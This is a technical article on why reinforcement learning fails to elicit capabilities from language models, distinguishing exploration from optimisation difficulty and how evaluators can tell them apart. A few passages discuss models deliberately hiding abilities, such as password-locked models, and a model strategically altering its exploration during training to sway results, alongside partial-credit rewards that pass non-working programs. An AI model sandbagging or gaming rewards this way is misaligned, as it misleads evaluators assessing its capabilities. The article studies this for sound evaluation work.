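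A base model's successes are an even worse guide to what other kinds of training can achieve. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the base model at every *k*. An evaluator who follows METR's standard can't assume that whoever obtains a stolen model will train it only with RL.

### Four regimes

Because a language model gives almost every text some probability, Li and Liu argue for asking which behaviours it can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call this set the model's *accessible support*. In their terms, training is elicitation if it changes probabilities within the set and creation if it enlarges the set.

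Their formal argument treats post-training as minimising a quantity borrowed from physics, the free energy:

*F*(*q*) = average of *E*(*x*, *y*) under *q* + β × KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the base model, *q* is the trained one, and *E* is an "energy" that is low for the answers *y* that the trainer wants to prompt *x*. KL is a standard measure of how far *q* has moved from *p*₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. Minimising *F* while keeping the probabilities summing to 1 gives

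*q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(−*E*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In RL the energy is the reward with its sign reversed, which leads to the log-odds formula in the previous section. For SFT, the energy that would make the model match its demonstrations is −β log(*p*_demo / *p*₀), where *p*_demo is the answer's probability among the demonstrations.

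In both cases, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by some factor, and no finite factor can raise a probability of zero. If the demonstrations include an answer that the base model gives zero probability, the energy becomes infinite and the description no longer applies.

Li and Liu then divide behaviours into four regimes:

| Regime | Before training | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
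| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model often produces the behaviour, and the demonstrations show it | SFT or preference training to stabilise it |
| Reweighting of rare behaviour | The behaviour appears only under repeated sampling | A way to recognise and reinforce the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, tools, interaction or rewards for partial progress |
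| Unsupported | The behaviour is outside the model's reach | New information, more pretraining or a different architecture |

The boundary between rare behaviour and a barrier depends on how many rollouts an evaluator can run. Success on the ten-choice task is rare for an evaluator who can run 500,000 rollouts, but behind a barrier for one who can run only 100. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single measure. An evaluator can still use the scheme to decide what to try next, such as repeated sampling for rare behaviour, or checkpoints or search for a task with a barrier.

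The formula explains less about the crossover experiments than it seems to. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms without a penalty for moving away from the base model. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were at first. So if those runs stayed within the base model's reach, the cause was either which answers were sampled (exploration) or how training used them (optimisation).

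One of the four objections Li and Liu answer is that RL does create capabilities, since checking an answer is often easier than demonstrating one. They agree that RL can help create capabilities, but credit the search, interaction or new information that accompanies the reward. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the label "RL", but it also makes their position hard to test, because ordinary RL already searches by sampling, and a defender could attribute any discovery to that search.

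They disagree that SFT is weak because it only imitates, and repeat that its results depend entirely on where the demonstrations came from. They also argue that the physics is more than a metaphor because the objective has the same mathematical form. They use terms like "barrier" only as shorthand and don't assume that training reaches equilibrium.

The last objection is that Li and Liu neglect optimisation. They respond that its importance depends on how common the behaviour already is. Many training methods may stabilise a common behaviour, but when a behaviour is rare, training has to sample and select the successes. They are right that no method can amplify a behaviour that never appears, but they understate the importance of optimisation when the behaviour is common. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, successes were plentiful and the rounding fix still made a large difference.

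### Learning beside somebody else's mistakes

Changing the prompts a model sees during RL can change what it explores. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B on about 8,800 maths problems. Each prompt also contained an incorrect solution to a different problem, written by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a warning that this draft might contain errors and an instruction to write a fresh solution. At test time Deng replaced the draft with "N/A", so any benefit had to come from what the model had learned.

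Deng varied whether the draft was correct and whether it belonged to the current problem. The untrained model scored 54.2% on MATH-500, and the trained versions, averaged over ten random seeds, scored as follows:

| Draft in the training prompt | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary RL) | 70.8% |
| Correct, same problem | Peaked at 57.2%, then fell to about 36% |
| Wrong, same problem | 70.4% |
| Correct, different problem | 69.0% |
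| Wrong, different problem | 72.0% |

With the correct draft for the same problem, the model learned to copy the answer. Deng suggests that a wrong draft for the same problem encouraged small edits to a bad solution, and that a correct draft for another problem served as a misleading analogy. An irrelevant wrong draft offered none of these shortcuts. The model trained on irrelevant wrong drafts wrote the longest and most varied attempts, which fits the idea that it explored more, but Deng presents this explanation as a hypothesis. The gain over ordinary RL was small, between 1.0 and 2.4 points across five late checkpoints.

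The claim that training found new behaviour depends on the AIME results. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model trained on irrelevant wrong drafts solved 72.6% of the 2025 problems and 71.7% of the 2026 problems, compared with 58.4% and 62.7% for the base model. Contamination is unlikely, because both competitions took place after the models' training data ended. On AIME 2024, which the models may have seen, ordinary RL did better than training on the drafts.

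Guessing is a much bigger problem. The base model's scores are close to the 64% that uniform random guessing would give, and a model whose wrong answers are more varied will guess more of the right numbers by chance. Two AI judges, with manual review of some cases, examined 174 correct answers to problems that the draft-trained model solved and at least one comparison model didn't. Only 8 had valid or mostly valid reasoning. All 65 of the comparison models' correct answers to problems that only they solved used faulty reasoning.

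Deng's best example is problem 8 from AIME 2026. The base model never got it right in 4,096 attempts, while the draft-trained model got it right 74 times, including five rigorous solutions. But ordinary RL got it right 157 times, with six valid or mostly valid solutions, so the drafts weren't necessary. The problem is better evidence that RL in general can produce successes not seen before training. However, zero successes in 4,096 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.07%, and the five rigorous solutions are a rate of only 0.12%. The base model might have produced a valid solution with a few thousand more attempts.

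Deng describes the result both as expanding what the model can do and as bringing out abilities that were "already present but dormant". The evidence doesn't show which description is right. It also comes from one model learning from one source of drafts in one subject, so it isn't clear whether irrelevant mistakes would help any other model.

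## How does each difficulty make the other worse?

A tiny success probability delays the first success and also slows training, even with perfect information about what would succeed. Both delays have the same cause, but a change that removes one can leave the other unchanged.

### One success in 10,000

In the two-outcome model, a single logit θ sets the chance *p* of a correct merging function. If *p* starts at 0.0001, θ starts at about −9.21 and has to rise to 0 for the success rate to reach 50%.

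Plain gradient ascent raises θ at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is only about 0.0001 at the start. Raising *p* to 50% takes about 10,017 units of time, as long as raising it from 50% to 99.99%.

The *natural gradient* sizes each step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities rather than its parameters. In this model, it divides the slope by *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves 1, so θ rises by 1 per unit of time and reaches zero after about 9.2 units.

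| Training method | Time to reach 50% | Average rollouts before a success turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 10,017 | 10,000 |
| Natural gradient | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a correct function | 10.2 | None needed |

The times assume exact gradients, which account for every possible output, including those nobody has sampled. An evaluator who has to sample gets a reward of zero for every failure, so the estimated gradient stays at zero until the first success, which takes 10,000 rollouts on average with either optimiser. Switching to the natural gradient therefore removes the optimisation difficulty but not the exploration difficulty. A correct demonstration removes both, if one is available and the model can imitate it.

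Theoretical results for larger problems are similar. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, with exact gradients, the number of natural-gradient updates needn't grow with the number of situations or actions. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain gradient ascent can need exponentially many updates, or even more, when the best action starts out very unlikely.

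Faster optimisation can make exploration worse. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reviews a proof that this can happen in natural-gradient training on sampled outputs, when every output earns some reward and the algorithm doesn't subtract a typical reward from each output's reward. Whenever the model samples an inferior output, training makes that output much more likely. Sampling it several times in a row can raise its probability so steeply that the model never samples the best output again.

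Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, propose a different correction. Near a poor policy, plain gradient ascent can at first make the best action even rarer, which they call self-trapping. Their method weights each action by how much better than average it is and how unlikely the policy was to choose it. They prove that, in simple choice problems, the time to escape a poor policy grows only logarithmically with how unlikely the better action was. A version that relies on sampling would still have to find that action.

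### What GRPO learns from a group

GRPO, the group-based RL method introduced earlier, makes the link between finding and learning unusually direct. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of rollouts, say 16.
2. Grade each one, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
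4. Make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If one rollout in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so the prompt has no effect on the update.

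*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calls these groups silent. With *G* rollouts, the chance of a silent group is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

With 16 rollouts per group, about 98% of groups are silent at *p* = 0.001 and about 85% at *p* = 0.99. The two cases look the same in a log of silent groups, but the difficulty at *p* = 0.001 is exploration, because there are no successes to learn from, while at *p* = 0.99 it is optimisation, because there are plenty of successes but almost no failures to compare them with.

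By the paper's formula, a group of 16 with one success gives an update about half as strong as a group split evenly between successes and failures, so GRPO makes good use of a rare success when one occurs. In the two-outcome model, GRPO with very large groups would take about 200 units of time to raise *p* from 0.0001 to 0.5. With groups of 16, it would take about 2,600, because nearly all the groups would contain no successes and so give no update.

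Silent groups are common in practice. The paper calculates from Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups would be silent with 8 rollouts, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. More rollouts can't help with problems that the model always solves, or with any that it has no chance of solving.

The earlier remedy of replacing silent groups with groups from new prompts is called *dynamic sampling*. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced it, reports reaching the same performance faster. But the extra rollouts can add a lot of computation. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a study of models that judge image quality, about 16% of GRPO's groups were silent. Replacing them improved the results slightly but required 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time, so the final system used GRPO without dynamic sampling.

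Dynamic sampling also does little for the hardest prompts, which are usually the first it discards. An evaluator could instead keep a prompt and sample until it produces both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 rollouts on average, where *p* is the success rate. That is about 10 rollouts at *p* = 0.1 and 10,000 at *p* = 0.0001, so the evaluator still faces the original search problem.

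*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on hard prompts, dynamic sampling increases the average penalty for a wrong answer far more than the average reward for a right one. It argues that the model then learns to avoid particular mistakes without getting much better at producing the right answer. But the positive and negative advantages still add up to zero in any group that contains both right and wrong answers, so the size of this effect in a real run is uncertain.

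### Training that narrows its own search

In RL, the model trains on its own rollouts, so every update changes which answers it is likely to sample next. If training makes one kind of answer dominant too early, a strategy required for a later problem may become too rare to sample.

For example, a model might merge meetings in two ways. In 90% of rollouts it compares every pair, and in 10% it sorts the list first. Both methods work on short lists, but the model makes more mistakes when it sorts, so training on short lists favours comparing pairs. Suppose this training reduces sorting to one in 1,000 rollouts, and the evaluator then moves on to very long lists, where only sorting is fast enough. If 80% of the sorting programs are correct, the trained model needs 1,250 rollouts on average to succeed once, whereas the untrained model would have needed about 12.

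Researchers usually track this narrowing with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a 97% probability and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

Several groups have measured falling entropy during RL. In the preliminary experiments of the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), entropy often dropped rapidly, and runs where it collapsed early generally did worse on test problems. *UloRL* (2025) found a gradual decline in three models and traced it to continued training on tokens that the model already predicted with high confidence. When training skipped those tokens in successful answers, entropy rose instead. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews earlier work suggesting that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but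 doesn't prevent it.

Low entropy doesn't always mean that a model has lost something useful, since a model should also be confident when it has learned the right answer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relation between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task, and that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy. The share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts is more direct evidence of such a loss. In Yue and colleagues' longer run, that share fell while single-attempt accuracy rose, as one would expect if training had narrowed the search.

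### Easy problems that crowd out hard ones

Training on several problems at once can make a hard one even harder to learn. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) show in *Ray Interference* how this happens with only two problems, each with two possible answers. The model has one parameter for each problem and a third that both share. Raising the shared parameter helps with the first problem and hurts with the second.

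If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the values of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two problems, exact gradient ascent changes the second problem's success rate at a speed of

2*s*₂² − *s*₁*s*₂

This is negative whenever *s*₂ is less than half of *s*₁. If the model solves the easy problem 30% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, *s*₁ is 0.21 and *s*₂ is 0.0475, so the hard problem's success rate falls even though training is meant to raise it. Under these equations, it drops to about 1.2% and starts to recover only when the easy problem's success rate is nearly 98%.

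By then the hard problem has also become much harder to explore. As its success rate falls from 5% to 1.2%, the share of 16-sample groups with no successes rises from 44% to over 80%. The interference began as an optimisation difficulty, since every update in the calculation used the exact gradient, but it created an exploration difficulty for anyone who has to sample.

When Schaul and colleagues trained a model on eight competing problems, it learned most of them one at a time, and the pauses between them grew exponentially longer. Supervised learning on the same two-problem example had no such pauses, because its slope of 1 − *p* stays large when *p* is small.

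Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, looked for the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They picked 256 hard maths problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and trained on them with and without easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. In some runs they also gave hints, described below. The scores for the hard problems are for the training problems themselves, so they measure whether RL could learn them at all:

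| Training problems | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| 256 hard with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard with hints, 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut single-attempt success on hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, while the score on the AIME competition rose by 12 points. An evaluator who looked only at AIME would have thought the mixture was an improvement. The model could still solve a quarter of the hard problems when given 16 attempts, which means that much of the drop was a loss of reliability.

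Some of the drop may be dilution, because hard problems make up a smaller share of a larger set. But dilution less easily explains what Qu and colleagues found in another experiment, where they trained on just two problems. Adding an unrelated easy problem made the hard one much slower to learn than it was alone, while adding a closely related easy problem did far less harm.

### Partial credit

Partial credit lets training compare attempts before any of them fully succeeds. If the merging function earns a tenth of a point for each check it passes, some attempts in a group of 16 failures will usually score higher than others. Schaul and colleagues suggest this kind of reward shaping as one way to keep getting a training signal from hard problems.

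Partial credit can also lead training to a second-best answer and leave it there. Mei and colleagues' three-answer example is in effect a case of partial credit, because the second-best answer earns almost as much as the best. Exact gradient ascent took more than 7,000 updates to leave the second-best answer. If only the best answer had earned a reward, the same procedure would have made it the most common answer after about 150 updates. But the best answer started at 1%, so without partial credit an evaluator who had to sample would have needed about 100 rollouts to get the first reward. Partial credit gives a signal almost immediately.

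A partial score may also reward programs that don't do the task. If six of the ten checks use lists with no overlapping meetings, a program that returns its input unchanged passes all six. Training could settle on this program without the model learning to merge anything. The evaluator would have solved the exploration problem by replacing the task with an easier one. Reducing the partial credit once complete successes appear should limit both problems, but it won't help if training has already made the other approaches too rare to sample.

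### Easier problems and hints

A curriculum starts with easier problems in the hope that the skills will carry over to harder ones. This can work when the hard task consists of steps that the easy tasks teach, as in the earlier ten-choice example. Qu and colleagues' results suggest that a curriculum helps little with hard problems that have less in common with the easy ones. Some curricula choose the problems the model is improving on fastest. Schaul and colleagues warn that this amplifies interference, because it gives even more training to what the model is already learning fastest.

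A hint lets the model start closer to success on the hard problem itself. In POPE, the model gets the opening of a human solution and is told to continue from there. Qu and colleagues tried openings of different lengths and used the shortest that led to at least one success. They alternated between training on problems with hints and on the same problems without them, and never rewarded the model for copying the human text.

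Training with hints also raised success on the hard problems when no hint was given, and largely kept the easy problems from interfering with learning the hard ones. Qu and colleagues think the model learns how to finish from a promising position, then only has to find its own way to a similar one. To test this, they told a model not to repeat or rephrase any of the hint. It did better on problems with hints and worse on those without. Restating the hint seems to have connected the second half of the solution to a beginning that the model could produce by itself.

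The model may come to depend on the hint, as Deng's model did when its training prompts contained the correct solution. Giving only the short opening of a solution leaves most of the work to the model, but somebody still has to know the solution, so this can't be done for a conjecture that nobody has proved.

### Demonstrations before RL

A few demonstrations helped RL get started on the password-locked models, but fine-tuning on complete human solutions worked much less well in Qu and colleagues' experiments. The fine-tuned model solved 2.0% of the hard problems on one attempt, compared with 13.6% after ordinary RL, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Running RL after fine-tuning on demonstrations gave almost no gain over RL alone.

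Long training on the solutions made the model memorise them, which left too little variety for RL to work with. Stopping early left the model partway between its own style and the human one, unable to produce either reliably. A milder version, which combined the human openings with the model's own successful endings, still reached only 5.1%.

The locked models probably did better because they had recently learned the skill that the locking suppressed, whereas Qwen had to imitate a way of reasoning it didn't normally use. Demonstrations can therefore help a model succeed for the first time while damaging the search that RL depends on afterwards.

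### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over more options, which counteracts early narrowing. This bonus rescued the stuck runs in the 5 × 5 grid. Mei and colleagues prove that it also makes training with exact gradients converge exponentially fast, instead of at the 1/*t* rate.

However, the bonus slightly changes the goal that training converges on. In the two-outcome model, a bonus of strength τ makes θ = 1/τ the best value. The success rate levels off at 99.3% with τ = 0.2 and at 73% with τ = 1. The evaluator has to shrink the bonus over time to get the full success rate, as the grid experiment did.

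Evidence from language models is mixed. In the Skywork experiments, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 preserved entropy better than one of 0.001 and gave better test results. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research that found a fixed bonus isn't always enough to stop entropy collapse. When Qu and colleagues added a bonus on their hard problems, entropy rose sharply early in training, the model never recovered, and it solved no more problems than with ordinary RL. Letting the probability of rare successful tokens grow faster, another of DAPO's changes, also raised entropy without helping.

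These results can all be right. A bonus can preserve several approaches that already work some of the time, but if the model has found none that work, the bonus doesn't guide it towards one. Extra randomness also makes long answers harder to complete. If it adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 500 tokens, only about 0.7% of answers will avoid one.

Rewarding pass@*k* instead of scoring each attempt separately can discourage training from concentrating on one approach, but it has a similar limit. If all *k* attempts fail, the reward is still zero. In Qu and colleagues' tests, larger values of *k* made results on hard problems steadily worse.

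### Learning to look and learning to use

Each difficulty can also keep the other from being solved when the task includes gathering information. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that have one episode to explore and are then scored on how well they do the task.

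One example is a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Searching for ingredients earns no reward unless the robot can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it has found some. Early in training it does both badly, so even a good search can lead to a bad meal. Training then discourages searching, which gives the robot even fewer chances to practise cooking.

Liu and colleagues reduce this to a choice among a few buttons. One button reveals which of the others will give a reward in the next episode. At first the agent doesn't know how to use the information, so the revealing button seems worthless. If there are eight buttons and the agent presses one at random 10% of the time, it will then try the revealing button only about once in 80 episodes. In a larger test, agents had to learn where coloured buses went, and one version provided a map. Agents trained with two of the standard methods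 ignored the map and the useful buses, and did no better than an agent that hadn't explored at all.

Liu and colleagues' solution is to train the two skills separately. During training, a label identifies each kitchen, so the robot can learn to cook as if it already knew where everything was. It also learns which facts about the kitchen matter for cooking. A second policy then earns rewards for discovering those facts, regardless of how good the meals are. They prove that this needs far fewer samples in the button problem than training both skills together, but the method relies on a label that an evaluator may not have for a new task.

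A coding agent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it can run its merging function on sample input before submitting it, but rarely fixes the errors it finds. Running the program then uses tokens without raising the pass rate, so RL may teach the agent to stop checking. An evaluator could avoid this by first training the agent to repair broken programs using their error messages. Once repairs usually work, checking raises the pass rate enough to justify the extra tokens, and ordinary RL can reinforce it.

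## How can an evaluator tell which difficulty is at work?

When a model scores badly after training, an evaluator can compare its usual performance with its best attempts during training. If even the best attempts were poor, the difficulty was exploration, because the model never found much good behaviour to learn from. If some were excellent, the difficulty was optimisation, because the model found good behaviour but training didn't make it consistent.

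### The best attempt and the usual one

Berseth turns this comparison into a number, which he calls practical sub-optimality:

best experience − learned policy

Both terms are returns, meaning the total reward from one attempt. In a game without chance, the best experience is the agent's highest-scoring attempt so far, because the agent could match it by repeating the same moves. Where chance plays a part, that attempt may have been a fluke, so Berseth averages the top 5% of all attempts instead. He also averages the top 5% of recent attempts, which is a fairer target for an algorithm such as DQN, which trains on its stored recent play. Berseth points out that DQN often fails to learn from those better attempts even though it still has them available.

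He tested DQN and PPO with four random seeds on tasks that included Atari games, simplified versions of them, and simulated robots. On many of the harder tasks, the agent's best experience was two to three times as good as what the policy had learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy's score stayed near zero even though the agent regularly produced much better runs. On HalfCheetah, a running robot task that standard algorithms now handle easily, there was almost no gap between the two.

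Berseth makes results from different games comparable by dividing each gap by the difference between the best experience and the untrained policy. Across five representative Atari games, the normalised gap for recent experience was about 0.68, so the agents had captured about a third of the improvement available in their own recent play. DQN scored higher than PPO on average but left more of its recent experience unused, and Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN.

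An exploration bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised the scores of both algorithms, but it widened the gap between the agents' best attempts and the learned policy because it improved the best attempts more. Larger networks also had larger gaps.

Some of the gap may come from randomness in the agent's actions rather than from failed learning. DQN makes occasional random moves during training, and in a simplified version of Breakout these moves disrupted the agent's play. When the agent always chose the move it rated highest, its score came close to the average of its top 5%. An evaluator should therefore also test the trained model with this randomness switched off, although doing so lowered the score on HalfCheetah.

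Ordinary variation can also put an agent's best scores well above its average. If its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the mean, the top 5% will average about twice the mean even if the agent has forgotten nothing. Berseth partly addresses this problem by including games without chance, where replaying the best moves gives the same score. In those games, the variation comes from the agent's own choices, which training could in principle make more consistent.

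### Why the gap means less for a language model

Suppose a language model writes a correct merging function in 10% of rollouts and nobody has trained it on the task. The chance that at least one of 64 rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. The best return is therefore almost certainly 1, ten times the average of 0.1, but this gap can't be the result of failed optimisation because no one has tried to optimise the model on the task.

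When rewards are pass-or-fail, averaging the top 5% of rollouts doesn't help to tell the two difficulties apart. Given plenty of rollouts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has successes in a fifth of its top 5%, so the top 5% averages 0.2. For any success rate below 5%, this average is 20 times the overall mean, regardless of the effect of training.

The gap shows that the search is finding successes, but to diagnose optimisation difficulty, the evaluator also needs to know that the training updates included those successes and the model still didn't improve. A training log can record how many successful rollouts on each problem went into an update. If the model starts at a 10% success rate and training samples a problem 16 times in each of 20 updates, the updates will include about 32 successes. If 1,000 new rollouts on the problem still succeed about 10% of the time, training has failed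 to make use of those successes. If training sampled the problem in only one update, that update probably included one or two successes, too few to blame the optimiser.

### Splitting the missing reward in two

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measure both parts of a shortfall in the same units. Their agents are language models that learn from the record of earlier episodes in their prompt, with no change to the weights. An agent's *regret* is the best possible return minus the return it got. To split the regret, Grams and colleagues use an *oracle*, a program that makes the best possible use of whatever the agent has seen so far:

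exploration gap = best possible return − oracle's return

exploitation gap = oracle's return − agent's return

Since the oracle never wastes information, it can only fall short of the best possible return because the agent hasn't seen enough.

In their worked example, an agent gives up reward in one episode to investigate an unfamiliar route:

| | Before the detour | During the detour |
|---|---|---|
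| Best possible return | 15 | 15 |
| Oracle's return | 9 | 12 |
| Agent's return | 9 | 3 |
| Regret | 6 | 12 |
| Exploration gap | 6 | 3 |
| Exploitation gap | 0 | 9 |

The agent's regret doubled from 6 to 12, but its exploration gap halved from 6 to 3, because it had discovered something that would let it earn a reward of 12 next time. The other 9 points of regret came from the exploring itself.

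The exploitation gap differs from optimisation difficulty because it includes reward that the agent deliberately gave up, and because it concerns how the agent uses information in its prompt.

Grams and colleagues tested models in mazes and grids of rooms containing balls of different values. An agent could collect at most three balls within a limited number of steps, so a program could calculate the best route among the balls the agent had seen. Most models explored poorly, and they covered less of the space when the task required longer planning. Models with stronger reasoning tended to explore better.

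Few real tasks have such a convenient oracle. Grams and colleagues accept that finding the optimal use of an agent's knowledge is intractable in many environments, and warn that an inconsistent approximation could make the results ambiguous. They also tried using a language model as the oracle, but its returns weren't a reliable measure.

Pass-or-fail tasks with sound checks are an exception, because the oracle only has to resubmit any answer that passed. If every problem is solvable, the average exploration gap after *n* rollouts is 1 − pass@*n*, and the exploitation gap is pass@*n* − pass@1. For Zhang and colleagues' 4B base model on AIME, with 256 attempts per problem, the exploration gap was 38.4 points before RL and 38.6 after, while the exploitation gap fell from 51.3 to 41.6. On this measure, RL made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, but did not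 narrow the exploration gap.

The division of the shortfall between exploration and optimisation depends on the number of attempts allowed. With 16 attempts instead of 256, the base model's exploration gap is 69.0 points and its optimisation gap is 20.7 points, so most of the same shortfall now counts as exploration. More attempts also allow more lucky guesses, which make the exploration gap look smaller.

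### Changing one thing at a time

Measurements like these suggest a diagnosis, which the evaluator can test by changing one part of the procedure and keeping the rest fixed. It makes sense to start with the changes that take the fewest resources.

The evaluator can draw perhaps ten times as many rollouts from the untrained model and read any that succeed. If successes appear and training with a larger search then works, the original search was too small. If none appear, the rule of three still gives an upper limit on the success rate, but the checks may be rejecting good answers. A sufficiently capable model could also make success rare strategically, by altering its exploration during training to influence the outcome.

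An evaluator can give the model a hint or a demonstration. If showing it the opening lines of a solution raises its success rate from almost nothing to 30%, the model can probably manage the later steps and was failing to find the beginning. If training it on complete demonstrations barely helps, the problem can't only be that the model rarely finds correct solutions on its own.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 written solutions from DeepSeek-R1 greatly improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting held-out solutions. They may have imitated the wording without learning to use the method, or they may have lacked abilities that the method depends on. An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from demonstrations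 alone.

An evaluator can test for optimisation difficulty by collecting a fixed set of successful rollouts and training several copies of the original model on it with different optimisers, learning rates or random seeds. In ordinary RL, a better optimiser may also raise the score by improving exploration, but that can't happen when the data is fixed. If one setting reaches 80% on new problems and another 20%, the gap is due to optimisation. If every setting does equally badly, the examples may be too few or too narrow, or the settings may share a fault.

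When RL beats SFT, Li and Liu recommend trying SFT on answers that a reward or checker has selected, which frozen data also makes possible. If this matches RL, RL's advantage came from finding and selecting better examples.

If the evaluator adds partial credit to the reward, complete successes have to rise too, not just the partial scores. Adding extra checks to the reward instead tests whether answers that scored well under the original checks were any good.

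Behaviour alone can mislead an evaluator. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes an agent on a 5 × 5 grid that earns 10 points for reaching the far corner. If it falls into a pit, it normally loses 10 points and the game ends. If a student changes the pit's value to +5, the agent starts going into pits, even though the corner is still the better choice. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, and rewards lose 5% of their value for every step of delay, so at the start the route to the corner is worth about 6.4 points and the route to the nearest pit about 4.0. The agent has settled on the pit because it hasn't explored enough, but an evaluator who saw only its behaviour could easily blame the new reward.

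If the student raises the pit's value to +20, the route to the pit is worth about 16.9 points, and diving in becomes the best policy. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but more exploration would fix only the first. As Jueng emphasises, an evaluator can see the difference by comparing the agent with the optimal policy, which is easy to calculate for 25 squares but usually unknown for a language model.

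An evaluator can test the elicitation procedure on a model whose best performance is already known, such as a password-locked model whose score with the password is on record. If the procedure can't recover that performance, a low score on another model is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. If it can, the evaluator has some reason to trust the procedure on similar tasks.

An elicitation method that works on one kind of task may fail on another. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Prompting recovered the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, even when it had been hidden in two different ways. On a code-writing task with a new kind of locked model, only fine-tuning worked. An evaluator who had checked a set of prompts on the multiple-choice questions would have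 wrongly expected them to work for code.

No single outcome settles the diagnosis, because each has at least one other explanation:

| Change | Outcome | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample more | Successes appear | Exploration difficulty at the old budget | Lucky guesses, or checks that accept bad answers |
| Sample more | Still no successes | Success is rarer still, or the ability is absent | Checks that reject good answers, or too few tokens per attempt |
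| Hint or demonstration | Success rises sharply | Exploration difficulty | The hint gave away the answer, or the training taught the skill |
| Hint or demonstration | Little change | Optimisation difficulty, or an absent ability | Demonstrations that don't suit the model |
| Retrain on fixed successes | Results vary widely with the optimiser or seed | Optimisation difficulty | A test with too few problems to give a stable score |
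| Retrain on fixed successes | Every run does badly | Poor data, or an ability the model lacks | A fault shared by all the settings |
| Change the reward | Complete successes start to rise | The old reward gave too little signal | The new reward gives away part of the solution |
| Change the reward | The old reward was high, but answers fail the new checks | A wrong objective | New checks that are themselves faulty |
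| Known ceiling | The procedure falls short | A weak procedure | Hiding the ability damaged it |
| Known ceiling | The procedure reaches the ceiling | A sound procedure for similar cases | The hidden ability was unusually easy to recover |

### Two invented cases

In this invented example, two evaluators train copies of the same model on different tasks. Each uses RL on 100 problems with 160 rollouts per problem, and each trained model then solves 4% of 200 new problems.

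The first task is to convert old accounting files to a new format. The model easily solves four of the training problems, but the log contains only eight successes in 15,360 rollouts on the other 96. The evaluator picks 20 of those 96 problems and samples the untrained model 5,000 times on each. The model succeeds at least once on 18 of them, and about 50 times in all. In the successful rollouts, the model notices that the dates are four years out and realises that the files count days from 1904 instead of 1900.

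The evaluator then adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to check which year the dates count from, and 45% of rollouts succeed. After training on those successes with the sentence removed, the model solves about 70% of new files, and three random seeds give similar results. Training works well once it has enough successes, so the diagnosis is exploration difficulty. The added sentence didn't supply the year, and the model had occasionally worked it out unaided, so the prompt probably didn't give away the answer.

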